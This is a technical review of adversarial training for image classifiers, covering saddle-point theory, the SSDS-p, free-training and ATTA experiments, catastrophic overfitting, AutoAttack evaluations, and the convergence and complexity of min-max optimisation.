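The game does have a saddle point, where neither side can improve alone. In the one Balcan and colleagues constructed, the attacker uses the full budget on robust features. On a non-robust feature, the attacker shifts the mean exactly to zero, which in the example means subtracting 0.01 and leaving half the budget unused. The feature then carries no information that the linear model can use, so the best weight for it is zero. With a weight of zero, changing the feature doesn't affect the loss, so the attacker cannot gain by using the other half of the budget.

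They also proved that every saddle point of this game has the same weights, which are zero on all non-robust features, so the saddle point is a robust classifier by their definition. That definition depends only on means. A feature with the same average in both classes but differently shaped distributions would count as non-robust, even if a nonlinear classifier could use it to tell the classes apart under attack.

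The hinge loss is convex in the perturbation, so the minimax theorem does not apply, but a saddle point still exists, as it can in robust logistic regression. A network may therefore still have a saddle point even though its loss is not concave in the perturbation.

Full best responses miss this saddle point because every perturbation of the feature is equally bad when the weight is zero, so the attacker has no reason to choose the one that holds the saddle point in place. The corollary to Danskin's theorem fails when there is a tie like this. The formula for the worst perturbation uses the sign of the weight, so it gives no shift when the weight is zero. In the example, the mean would return to 0.01 and the next model would use the feature again, even if training had started with the right weights.

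For a linear model there is a way around this. Substituting the worst perturbation into the objective turns the hinge loss into

$$\max\big(0,\;1-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the example with one feature, each unit of weight gains at most 0.01 from the feature and costs 0.02 through the new term, so the best weight is zero. Balcan and colleagues call minimising this objective optimal adversarial training, and proved that its solution gives zero weight to every non-robust feature.

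### Results on synthetic data and digits

For the synthetic test, Balcan and colleagues used one strong feature that matches the label 70% of the time and 2,000 weak features with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01. They set the perturbation budget to 0.02, trained for 50 rounds on 10,000 points, and tested on 1,000. Robust accuracy is exact because, for a linear model, one can calculate whether any perturbation within the budget changes the prediction.

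| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered data | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating attack and training | 100% | 0% |
| Worst case in closed form | 70% | 70% |

Each weak feature carries little information about the class, but the average of 2,000 of them separates the classes almost perfectly. If an attacker reverses all their means, the average predicts the wrong class almost every time. The closed-form method relies on the strong feature, which is right 70% of the time and barely changes under a shift of 0.02. The weights of the alternating method also kept fluctuating, as the theory predicts, although the penalty in this test was much too weak for the non-convergence theorem to apply.

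The second test used a linear classifier to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, with 8,000 training images and 1,500 test images. Each round was one attack followed by five gradient steps on the weights. With a budget of 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 80% for the closed-form method and about 20% for the alternating method, whose weights changed almost three times as much per round. At 96/255, robust accuracy was about 50% for the closed-form method and 0% for the alternating method. At 128/255, it was 0% for both.

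Balcan and colleagues then varied the number of gradient steps per round. With one step, the alternating and closed-form methods had similar robust accuracy. With two steps, the alternating method lost about 10 percentage points, and with three it lost almost 20, while the closed-form method improved slightly.

Danskin's theorem explains the result for one step. As long as no weight is exactly zero, the gradient of the closed-form objective equals the gradient of the loss at the current worst perturbation. A method that recomputes the attack before every weight update therefore takes the same steps as the closed-form method. The two differ only if the method updates the weights again without recomputing the attack.

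The one-feature example confirms this. When each step has size 0.1 and follows a new attack, the weight falls from 0.03 to around zero and then stays between −0.001 and 0.003. With full best responses, the weight swings between −0.01 and 0.03, a range ten times as wide.

Standard adversarial training of networks usually updates the weights once per attack. The result of Balcan and colleagues is therefore evidence against training too long on old perturbations, but much weaker evidence against the standard method. They acknowledge that their analysis assumes exact best responses, which PGD and stochastic gradient descent may not find.

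### Whether coupled dynamics would find it

Balcan and colleagues did not test coupled dynamics, but these are easy to work out for the example with one feature. If the attacker shifts the mean by s, the loss is 1 − w(0.01 + s) + ½w², and the saddle point is w = 0, s = −0.01. When w and s take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 from w = 0.01 and s = 0, their distance to the saddle point falls by about 99% in 100 steps. The attacker's shift builds up gradually and settles at −0.01, which cancels the feature. The best-response attacker never picks this value.

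This works because the loss in the example is strictly convex in w and linear in s, so it is convex-concave. The full game lacks this property because the hinge has a flat part. For example, with w = 1, an input x = 1.1 with label 1, and a budget of 0.2, the unperturbed margin is 1.1. The loss and its gradient are then both zero, so gradient ascent from u = 0 never moves, even though the worst perturbation, u = −0.2, gives a loss of 0.1. Coupled dynamics could therefore stop with some perturbations far from their worst values.

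The existence proof depends on a linear classifier and independent features, and no comparable proof shows that a trained neural network has a saddle point. Even if one exists, the dynamics may circle it or settle elsewhere, because the loss is not convex in the weights either. The closed-form shortcut is also unavailable for networks, a case Balcan and colleagues leave to future work.

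## Accuracy under attack and training cost, compared

No theorem covers coupled training of a neural network, so the evidence for using it there is experimental. Esfandiari and colleagues tested SSDS-p, the version that projects the perturbations into the budget, against well-known methods of the time. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack roughly matched that of standard adversarial training, and each epoch took less than a quarter of the time. But other results in the paper cast doubt on how well the attacks measured robustness, and there seems to be no independent test.

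### The SSDS experiments

The experiments used a budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. In the minibatch version for networks, the weights move at every minibatch, but each perturbation moves only once per epoch. Besides ordinary training and SGDA, the comparison includes these methods:

- PGD-7 is standard adversarial training with seven attack steps.
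- TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty measures how much the network's prediction changes when an attack perturbs the image.
- Free-8 is the method of Shafahi and colleagues, with eight updates in a row on each minibatch.
- Fast FGSM is the method of Wong and colleagues, which takes one FGSM step from a random starting point.
- FeatureScatter chooses perturbations that scatter the network's internal features, without using the labels.

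| Training method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | Seconds per epoch | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | SVHN, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.82% | 5.93% | – | 0.00% | 0.3% |
| PGD-7 | 85.70% | 44.90% | 1,269 | 22.60% | 47.9% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 1,006 | – | – |
| Free-8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 289 | 25.88% | – |
| Fast FGSM | 83.12% | 45.18% | 296 | – | – |
| FeatureScatter | 90.00% | 70.50% | 3,132 | 47.20% | 62.9% |
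| SGDA | 81.97% | 44.32% | – | 16.33% | 52.52% |
| SSDS-p | 82.91% | 45.89% | 291 | 19.01% | 61.39% |

The CIFAR results are for a WideResNet and the SVHN results are for a ResNet50. On CIFAR-10, SSDS-p was one point more accurate than PGD-7 under attack, but almost three points less accurate on unaltered images. Free-8 was more accurate than SSDS-p on both attacked and unaltered images, and took the same time per epoch. TRADES took over three times as long per epoch, but its accuracy under attack was almost 11 points higher.

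On CIFAR-100, SSDS-p was less accurate than PGD-7 both under attack and on unaltered images, where its accuracy of 50.85% was nine points lower. It did best on SVHN, where it beat PGD-7 by more than 13 points and its accuracy hardly changed when the attack took 100 steps instead of 20 (61.33%).

The times fit a simple count of forward-backward passes. PGD-7 needs eight passes per image and PGD-20 needs 21, which works out at about 159 and 143 seconds per pass. At that rate, the 291 seconds for SSDS-p pay for two passes, the same as FGSM training. In principle a single pass gives both gradients, but the minibatch version computes them separately. (The 289 seconds for Free-8 are harder to interpret, because one update takes one pass and all eight take eight.)

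Total training time also depends on the number of epochs. When Esfandiari and colleagues trained a smaller network, VGG19, the perturbation they tracked stopped changing only around epoch 300, when training as a whole also settled. If the WideResNet needed 300 epochs too, SSDS-p would take about 24 hours. PGD-7 would take 35 hours for 100 epochs, so SSDS-p's speed advantage would shrink from a factor of 4.4 to about 1.5.

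Some of the figures for rival methods come from other papers. The Free-8 accuracies on both CIFAR datasets are identical to those Shafahi and colleagues published for a budget of 8/255, which is about 5% larger than 0.03. The TRADES accuracy on unaltered images is the same as that of the network the TRADES developers released. Small differences between rows could therefore reflect different budgets, networks or training recipes.

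Esfandiari and colleagues report no repeated runs. Shafahi and colleagues ran Free-8 five times, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.14 points on unaltered images and 0.19 under PGD-20 with 20 random restarts. If SSDS-p varies as little, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of a full point.

### What the multipliers add

SGDA is the same scheme as SSDS-p without the multipliers, so the accuracy gap between the two is the best available measure of what the multipliers contribute. Under PGD-20, the gap on CIFAR-10 is 1.6 points with the WideResNet and 1.4 with a ResNet50. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding gaps are 2.7 and 1.5 points. The gap is much larger on SVHN, at almost nine points.

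The 2.7-point gap seems to depend heavily on the attack. On the same CIFAR-100 networks, it was only 0.4 points under a ten-step attack and 0.1 under a 40-step attack. SSDS-p also gained 0.9 to 2.7 points on unaltered CIFAR images, so much of its advantage may come from generally better training rather than from stronger perturbations.

One possible cause is the learning rate. The multiplier λ scales every weight update and started at 4, so unless the base learning rate compensated, SSDS-p initially took larger steps than SGDA. Esfandiari and colleagues instead credit better exploration of the perturbations. In the examples they plot, SGDA quickly pushes perturbations to the limit, while SSDS-p increases them gradually. Running SSDS-p with λ fixed at 1 would help separate the two explanations, but they did not do this.

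All of these accuracy comparisons use projection. The main argument for multipliers is that they can handle budgets for which projection is hard, but no experiment in the paper tests such a budget.

### Signs that the attacks were weak

On CIFAR-10, the SSDS-p WideResNet kept 81.21% accuracy under FGSM, 1.7 points below its accuracy on unaltered images. The other adversarially trained networks in the comparison, excluding SGDA and FeatureScatter, lost 24 to 32 points. Esfandiari and colleagues present this as a strength of SSDS-p.

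A result for an undefended network suggests otherwise. An ordinarily trained ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 scored 47.96% on unaltered images, 43.66% under FGSM and 13.01% under PGD-20. A proper FGSM attack should have lowered accuracy much more on a network never trained against any attack. A single step of 0.007, the step size the paper gives for PGD, might have this small an effect, but the paper gives no step size for FGSM. The problem may not affect every test, because FGSM reduced the accuracy of an undefended WideResNet on CIFAR-10 to 35.23% and that of the SSDS-p network on SVHN by 21 points.

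The PGD results are also inconsistent. An undefended WideResNet on CIFAR-100 has 0.00% accuracy under PGD-20 in one table, but 9.61% under the stronger PGD-40 in another. On CIFAR-10, the SSDS-p network does slightly better against 100 steps (46.44%) than against 40 (45.61%). The undefended CIFAR-10 network has 5.93% accuracy under PGD-20, whereas Shafahi and colleagues measured 0.00% for theirs.

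The update rule for the perturbations can also serve as an attack if the weights stay frozen. On the same SSDS-p network, three attacks gave these results:

| Attack | Accuracy of the SSDS-p network |
|---|---|
| PGD | 45.89% |
| SGDA update | 49.18% |
| SSDS-p update | 53.53% |

Even against a fixed network, the SSDS-p update misses many perturbations that PGD finds. The multiplier v probably contributes, because it starts at 1 and pushes the change in every colour value towards zero, even while the perturbation is within its budget. For the training image that Esfandiari and colleagues tracked, v took about 180 epochs to reach zero, and the largest change settled at 0.026 instead of 0.03. During training the weights also change, which makes strong perturbations harder to find. The dynamics may still produce useful training examples, but these results are evidence that they don't find the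 worst case.

Esfandiari and colleagues also ran transfer attacks, which compute perturbations on one network and apply them to another:

| Network under attack | Source of the perturbations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, ResNet50 | ordinary network | 75.15% |
| SSDS-p, ResNet50 | ordinary network | 78.59% |
| PGD-7, ResNet50 | SSDS-p | 71.62% |
| SSDS-p, ResNet50 | PGD-7 | 78.53% |
| TRADES, WideResNet | ordinary network | 66.97% |
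| SSDS-p, WideResNet | ordinary network | 74.37% |
| TRADES, WideResNet | SSDS-p | 66.82% |
| SSDS-p, WideResNet | TRADES | 80.63% |

SSDS-p wins every comparison. However, the PGD-7 and TRADES networks were downloaded, and the paper does not report their accuracy on unaltered images in this test. The released TRADES network normally gets 84.92% of unaltered images right, so it lost 18 points to perturbations made for a different, undefended network. That is a large drop for a network that kept 56.61% accuracy under direct attack. A mismatch in how the test scaled its images could cause such a drop, and accuracy on unaltered images would have revealed the mismatch.

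### Free training and reused perturbations

Free training is close to SGDA because every update changes both the weights and the perturbations. The main difference is that SGDA updates each image's perturbation once per epoch, while Free-8 updates it eight times in a row before moving on. To keep the total number of updates the same, Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by eight.

Each attack step is a full FGSM step followed by clipping, so a perturbation value that starts at zero can only be −ε, 0 or ε. Each new minibatch starts from the previous minibatch's perturbations, even though the images are different.

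On CIFAR-10, going from two updates per minibatch to eight raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 33.92% to 46.82% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.45% to 85.96%. With ten updates, both were slightly lower than with eight. Training with eight updates (Free-8) took 785 minutes, about as long as ordinary training. Training the PGD-7 network in the same comparison took almost seven times as long, and it reached 45.84%. On ImageNet, a network trained with the free method for two days on four GPUs had 40% accuracy under PGD. These results are better evidence for updating weights and perturbations together than the SSDS experiments are, because they include total training times and repeated runs.

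In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the other assumption behind SSDS, that a perturbation from one epoch is still useful in the next. They made perturbations for networks from the three epochs before a given point in training, and measured how well these worked on the network at that point. The perturbations kept at least 93% of their effect, more than perturbations from separately trained networks did.

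The effect also accumulates across epochs. On CIFAR-10, taking one attack step per epoch and carrying the result over for ten epochs reached the same loss as a fresh 12-step attack. On MNIST, 40 epochs of single steps matched a fresh 35-step attack.

Their training method, ATTA, stores the perturbations and continues from them. This required solving two problems:

- Training normally crops and flips images at random, so a stored perturbation no longer lines up with its image. ATTA undoes the crop or flip before it stores the perturbation.
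- The weights change rapidly early in training, which makes early perturbations useless later. ATTA periodically discards all of them and starts again.

On CIFAR-10, ATTA reached accuracy comparable to standard adversarial training in about two hours instead of 33. Using one attack step per update instead of the ten in ten-step PGD would reduce the number of passes per update by a factor of 5.5, so the rest of the speedup presumably comes from training for fewer epochs.

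Zheng and colleagues found that robustness fell if they ignored the misalignment or stopped cropping and flipping. Esfandiari and colleagues do not discuss the issue, although SSDS stores perturbations in the same way. The issue may have lowered their accuracy. Their undefended ResNet50 got only 48% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, while *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 72.92% for the smaller PreActResNet-18.

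### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with a single attack step per update takes little compute but can cause catastrophic overfitting. The network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks, often within an epoch, while still resisting the attack used in training. This collapse explains the 0.00% robust accuracy that Wong and colleagues measured after training with FGSM from the unaltered image. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robust accuracy.

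FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear, so it can fail either because the network has become robust or because the loss surface has become so curved that the step ends where the loss is still low. In the second case, training effectively continues on unaltered images, and this cannot be detected from the training loss.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network every 100 minibatches to observe the collapse. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack dropped from 0.82 to zero, so the two had become unrelated. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack with small steps was 86%, so even an iterative attack can miss the collapse if it is weak.

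Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and this average stayed robust throughout. Along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but the network lost between 69% and 77% of its robust accuracy. Gradient descent on the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back.

Random starting points make the collapse less likely. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, describes several other remedies, including attacks that start from earlier perturbations. One such method, FGSM-MEP, builds its starting point from perturbations accumulated over previous epochs, according to *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026). Stored perturbations, which are central to SSDS, may therefore make training more stable as well as reduce computation.

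The SSDS-p networks show only half of the pattern. They resist FGSM almost completely, but their accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays near 46% under PGD with 10 to 100 steps, so they had not collapsed. A weak FGSM test is the simpler explanation for their FGSM results.

### AutoAttack and the published figures

PGD needs a step size, a number of steps and a loss function, and a poor choice of any of them can make a network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack removes these choices by running four attacks in a fixed configuration. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches and uses only the network's output scores, so misleading gradients do not affect it. An image counts as correctly classified only if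 all four attacks fail.

In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, a robust network correctly classifies 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images before any attack. A standard PGD attack leaves 29 correct. The first attack in AutoAttack leaves 27, and the second lowers this to 26. In a large-scale study, AutoAttack produced lower accuracies than the original publications reported for almost every defence.

The drop was especially large for FeatureScatter. There were already signs of this in the SSDS paper. With 20 attack steps, its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 70.50% to 62.40% when the attack used a loss based on the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. On SVHN, its accuracy fell 11 points when the number of PGD steps rose from 20 to 100. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who introduced AutoAttack in 2020, measured only about 37% for FeatureScatter on CIFAR-10.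 The clear winner in the SSDS comparison was therefore less robust than fast FGSM, which has 43.21% on the RobustBench list. TRADES fell much less, from 56.61% to 53.08%.

SSDS appears to have no published AutoAttack result. It is not among the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and colleagues distribute or the 21 methods that *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares. Results for other methods allow only a rough estimate. In that benchmark, accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20 by 2.4 points for PGD training and by 13.4 points for SSAT, a one-step method. Drops of these sizes would leave SSDS-p with about 43% or 33% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

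### Robust accuracy in 2026

The best CIFAR-10 network on the list that Croce and colleagues maintain has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a budget of 8/255 and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. It is a very large WideResNet from a 2024 paper by Bartoldson and colleagues. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first.

MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training, is second with 73.10%. Bunzel puts it first with 75.28%. The rankings and scores probably differ because RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model, which can lower a score below the AutoAttack figure. Bunzel's snapshot from July 2026 contains 98 CIFAR-10 models, none published after 2024.

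These networks are still less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary ones. Bunzel found that the 98 models averaged 7.6 points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. SSDS-p scored 11.9 points lower than the undefended WideResNet in its paper.

The leaderboard says little about training methods, because its entries differ in size, training data and schedule. According to Pan and Yao, leading models increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of generated images. Their benchmark removes these differences. Every method trains the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with no extra data, and they report the average of three runs:

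| Training method | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Standard deviation (AutoAttack) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 0.08 | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 0.15 | 117 |
| Free training | 75.20% | 44.34% | 0.17 | 33 |
| FGSM, no random start | 69.17% | 37.28% | 0.30 | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 5.33 | 32 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89% | 0.08 | 44 |
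| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 0.15 | 43 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 0.18 | 49 |

FGSM without a random start ends above zero here because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD-10, which is usually from before the collapse. The large spread for random starts suggests that they do not reliably prevent catastrophic overfitting over 100 epochs.

Averaging the weights over the course of training adds six points to PGD's accuracy under attack, several times what the multipliers added to SGDA's on CIFAR-10. The fast methods in the benchmark also use averaging, so they should be compared with PGD with averaged weights. Free training is six points behind that version of PGD, a much worse result than in its original comparison.

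FGSM-PGI is the method in this table most similar to SSDS. It starts each attack from information saved earlier in training, and comes within 0.6 points of PGD with averaged weights while taking 38% as long. The saved perturbations don't account for all of this result, because FGSM-PGI also penalises differences between the network's predictions for the starting point and for the final perturbation. Storage becomes a problem on larger datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB of GPU memory, compared with 4.6 GB for FGSM with a random start.

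In November 2026, Pan improved slightly on these results with a one-step method that checks for catastrophic overfitting after each epoch by measuring accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images. If this accuracy falls more than eight points below its best value so far, the method replaces the weights with their running average. Training also penalises differences between the network's outputs for unaltered and perturbed images.

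The method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, matching PGD with averaged weights, and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, where PGD reached 26.90%. A run took 63 minutes, about half as long as PGD training. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets and none of four did with them, although Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

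## Gradient dynamics without convexity or concavity

A network's loss is neither convex in the weights nor concave in the perturbations, so none of the convergence arguments for saddle-point dynamics apply. The weights and perturbations may keep changing forever, or they may stop at a pair that does not solve the saddle-point problem. Both can happen with f = sin(x + y), where x again stands for the weights and y for the perturbations.

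The function f(x, y) = sin(x + y) has the same slope in x and in y, so simultaneous descent in x and ascent in y leave x + y unchanged. Starting from x = y = 0, x falls and y rises at a constant speed forever, while the loss stays at 0. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) use this function in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* to show that a local saddle point need not exist. Such a point would have to be a minimum in x and a maximum in y, but wherever the slope of f is zero, f has a minimum in both variables or a maximum in both.

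Restricting the perturbation y to between −1 and 1 makes the dynamics converge, but not to a solution. The perturbation reaches 1 and stops, while x keeps falling until the loss is −1. At this x, y = 1 is the least harmful perturbation allowed, and y = −1 would raise the loss to 0.42. The best choice, x = −π/2, has a robust loss of −0.54.

### Local saddle points and local minimax points

A saddle point treats the two sides alike, whereas in adversarial training the attacker chooses a perturbation after seeing the network. Jin and colleagues proposed a local solution that respects this order. For a continuous function f, the pair (x*, y*) is a local minimax point if

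- y* is a local maximum of f(x*, y) over y, and
- for every small enough radius r, x* is a local minimum of

$$g_r(x)=\max_{\|y-y^*\|\le r} f(x,y)$$

The definition of a local minimax point allows a small change in y to maximise f after x moves, before the losses are compared. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) describes this as infinitesimal robust optimisation by the minimising side. Every local saddle point is also a local minimax point, because this change in y can only raise f.

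The converse fails for f = −x² + 5xy − y², an example from Jin and colleagues. With y fixed at 0, the loss is −x², so any change in x lowers it and (0, 0) is not a local saddle point. But if y is chosen after x, the loss is maximized at y = 2.5x, where it equals 5.25x². This is lowest at x = 0, so (0, 0) is a local minimax point and, in this case, also the global minimax solution. If y is chosen first, some choice of x makes the loss as low as we like, so the problem has no solution in that order.

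For smooth functions there is a test based on second derivatives. A stationary point is a local minimax point if f curves downwards in y in every direction and the matrix

$$\nabla_{xx}f-\nabla_{xy}f\,(\nabla_{yy}f)^{-1}\,\nabla_{yx}f$$

is positive definite. The first term is the curvature in x alone and the second is the contribution of the attacker's response. In the example they are −2 and 12.5. A strict local saddle point needs the first term to be positive by itself.

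Local minimax points need not exist either. Jin and colleagues show that f = y² − 2xy has none when x and y are both between −1 and 1.

### How much faster the attacker must move

Simultaneous dynamics have no built-in order of play, but different speeds can supply one. Suppose y takes steps of size a and x takes steps of size a/ρ, so that the attacker is ρ times as fast. Near (0, 0), the quadratic example then behaves as follows:

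| Speed ratio ρ | Continuous flow | Average change in distance per step, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | spirals outwards | +27% |
| 1 | repeats closed ellipses | +10% |
| 2 | spirals inwards | +0.25% |
| 4 | spirals inwards | −5% |
| 100 | approaches without spiralling | −1.1% |

The flow converges only for ρ above 1. At ρ = 2 it converges, but a step size of 0.1 is slightly too large to follow it. At ρ = 100, y stays close to its best response and x in effect descends the robust loss, but very slowly.

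Jin and colleagues give the general picture for twice-differentiable functions, in terms of the points that attract the flow from nearby:

- Strict local saddle points are stable at every speed ratio.
- For any fixed ratio, some functions have strict local minimax points that are unstable, and others have stable points that solve the problem in neither order of play.
- As the ratio goes to infinity, the stable points are exactly the strict local minimax points, apart from stationary points where the curvature in y is zero in some direction.

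The step-size ratio that a problem needs can be large. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) studies problems in which ascent in y cannot get stuck below the maximum. The condition number κ compares how sharply the gradients can change with how strongly the loss pulls y towards its maximum. If the ratio is of lower order than κ², descent-ascent can fail to find a stationary point of the robust loss, even with exact gradients. For κ = 100, the ratio should therefore be on the order of 10,000. Larger ratios only slow the weights down.

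Seven-step PGD makes seven attack steps per weight update, which for small steps resembles ρ = 7, though the comparison is loose because PGD uses signed steps and restarts the attack each time. With 128 images per minibatch, the minibatch version of SSDS updates the weights about 391 times for every step of a given perturbation. The step sizes matter too, but counted in updates the attacker is slower than the weights, whereas under this theory it should be faster.

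### Why the attacker's speed may not be the main problem

The second-derivative test doesn't suit ReLU networks well. Their loss is convex in the perturbation between kinks, so no strict local minimax point can lie inside the budget where the loss is twice differentiable. The perturbations must settle on a kink or at the edge of the budget.

Suppose every colour value sits at its limit and the gradient pushes it outwards. A small change in the weights then leaves the perturbation unchanged, so training is locally ordinary gradient descent on fixed inputs. Local saddle points and local minimax points coincide here, the dynamics do not rotate, and the speed ratio does not affect where training settles. The perturbation may still not be the worst one, because another corner of the budget can have a higher loss.

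Jin and colleagues give an example in which gradient dynamics cannot rest at the x that minimizes the robust loss. Their function is f = 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. For every x, the loss has two peaks in y, one near π and one near −π. At x = 0 the peaks are equally high and the robust loss reaches its minimum of 1. At either peak the slope in x has a magnitude of about 0.63, so descent moves x away from 0 and lowers the peak that y currently occupies.

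If the dynamics start at x = 0 and y = 1, y climbs to the positive peak and x moves to −1. They stop there, at a local saddle point with a loss of 0.39. The loss at the other peak has meanwhile risen to 1.65, so x has ended at one of its two worst values. A faster attacker would only climb the same peak sooner. Finding the other peak would require a search from several starting points, which a perturbation carried over from epoch to epoch does not provide.

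### Cycles that attract every method

Extragradient steps cure the circling of f = xy, but the cure depends on that function's special form. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, add a small term in y:

$$f(x,y)=xy+b\left(\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4\right),\qquad b=0.01$$

Half the squared distance to the origin now changes at the rate by²(1 − y²). This is positive near the origin, where the new term makes f convex in y, and mostly negative far away. Over one turn of a circle of radius R, y² averages R²/2 and y⁴ averages 3R⁴/8, so the average rate of change is zero at R² = 4/3. Trajectories from inside and outside approach a loop near that circle. The origin is the only stationary point, and trajectories move away from it.

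Hsieh and colleagues proved that stochastic descent-ascent, extragradient and optimistic steps all inherit such loops from the flow. Alternating updates, or a fixed number of steps on one side for each step on the other, do not help. Their assumptions are:

- Neither variable has constraints. The function has a bounded slope, its gradients are Lipschitz, and far from the origin the flow does not point outwards.
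- The noisy gradients are correct on average and have bounded variance.
- The step sizes go to zero, but not so fast that their sum is finite. For the methods named above, they may shrink as fast as 1/n or almost as slowly as 1/√n.

If the flow has an attracting loop, a run that starts close to it with small enough steps ends on it with a probability as near to one as desired. (The polynomial examples have a bounded slope only within a bounded region, which is enough near the loop.)

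Shrinking the steps can change where extragradient ends up. On f = xy, extragradient with a fixed step size a pulls the point inwards at a rate proportional to a. In the example, this pull is stronger than the outward push whenever a exceeds b, so extragradient with a fixed step of 0.1 reaches the origin. If the steps shrink, the pull fades and the method ends up on the loop instead. But Hsieh and colleagues still saw the methods settle around the spurious loops in their simulations with constant steps, and Adam, a popular adaptive optimiser, also failed on their examples.

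In a second example, an unstable loop surrounds a stable stationary point near (0.08, 0.41) and repels runs that approach from outside. This point would be undesirable for adversarial training, although Hsieh and colleagues call it desirable, because the curvature in y is about +0.37, which puts the attacker at a local minimum of the loss it is trying to maximize. The point is a solution only if y moves first. It becomes unstable when y is more than about 1.24 times as fast as x, which is consistent with the theory of speed ratios.

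These theorems exclude a perturbation budget, so they don't cover adversarial training as people run it. Loops can still occur with a budget, as in the earlier example of f = xy with limits on y.

### The difficulty of finding even a local solution

Perhaps some cleverer method could avoid all these traps. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, asked how much computation any method would need. They call a pair an approximate local solution if neither side can improve f by τ or more with a move of length at most δ. What this requires depends on δ, on the steepest slope G, and on the Lipschitz constant ℓ of the gradients:

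- For δ below τ/G, every point qualifies, because f cannot change by τ over so short a distance.
- For δ below √(2τ/ℓ), a solution always exists. Finding one is as hard as finding an approximate resting point of projected descent-ascent.
- For δ comparable to the size of the whole domain, a solution may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

With G = ℓ = 1 and τ = 0.01, the limits are 0.01 and about 0.14. Between these limits, the problem is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, by an argument like the one for fixed points. Its hardest problems, which include finding Nash equilibria of general games, have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

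A second result does not rely on any unproved assumption. A method that can only query values and gradients of f needs a number of queries that is exponential in at least one of 1/τ, ℓ, G and the dimension. Minimisation needs only on the order of ℓ/τ queries for the same kind of local solution, because each gradient step lowers the loss and the loss cannot fall forever, whereas descent-ascent has no quantity that decreases in this way.

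### Separate budgets and the later hardness results

The 2020 proof uses coupled constraints, in which the allowed values of y depend on x and the two must stay close together. Adversarial training has no such coupling, because the perturbation budget is the same whatever the weights are. Nor can the proof simply be carried over to separate constraints. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2020 proof covers even functions that are concave in y, which are tractable when the constraints are separate.

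The question stayed open until February 2026, when Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem remains PPAD-hard even when the only constraint is that each variable lies between 0 and 1. Hardness proofs for equilibria usually let one player imitate the other, but in a zero-sum game the other player gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni exploit this by encoding the bits of a logic circuit in whether pairs of variables are close together or far apart. A local solution must either assign correct values to the whole circuit, which is hard, or leave a pair close together that should be far apart, and that pair reveals the solution to a second hard problem.

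Stronger versions followed within months. In May, the paper on queries showed that any method also needs exponentially many queries under separate constraints. In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic functions in which each variable appears in at most three terms. In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, showed that the problem is CLS-hard, a weaker result than PPAD-hardness, even with one variable on each side. Their lower bound for deterministic methods is on the order of 1/√τ queries, or about 1,000 for τ = 10⁻⁶. This bound rules out fast convergence to high precision but still allows a rough answer to be found quickly.

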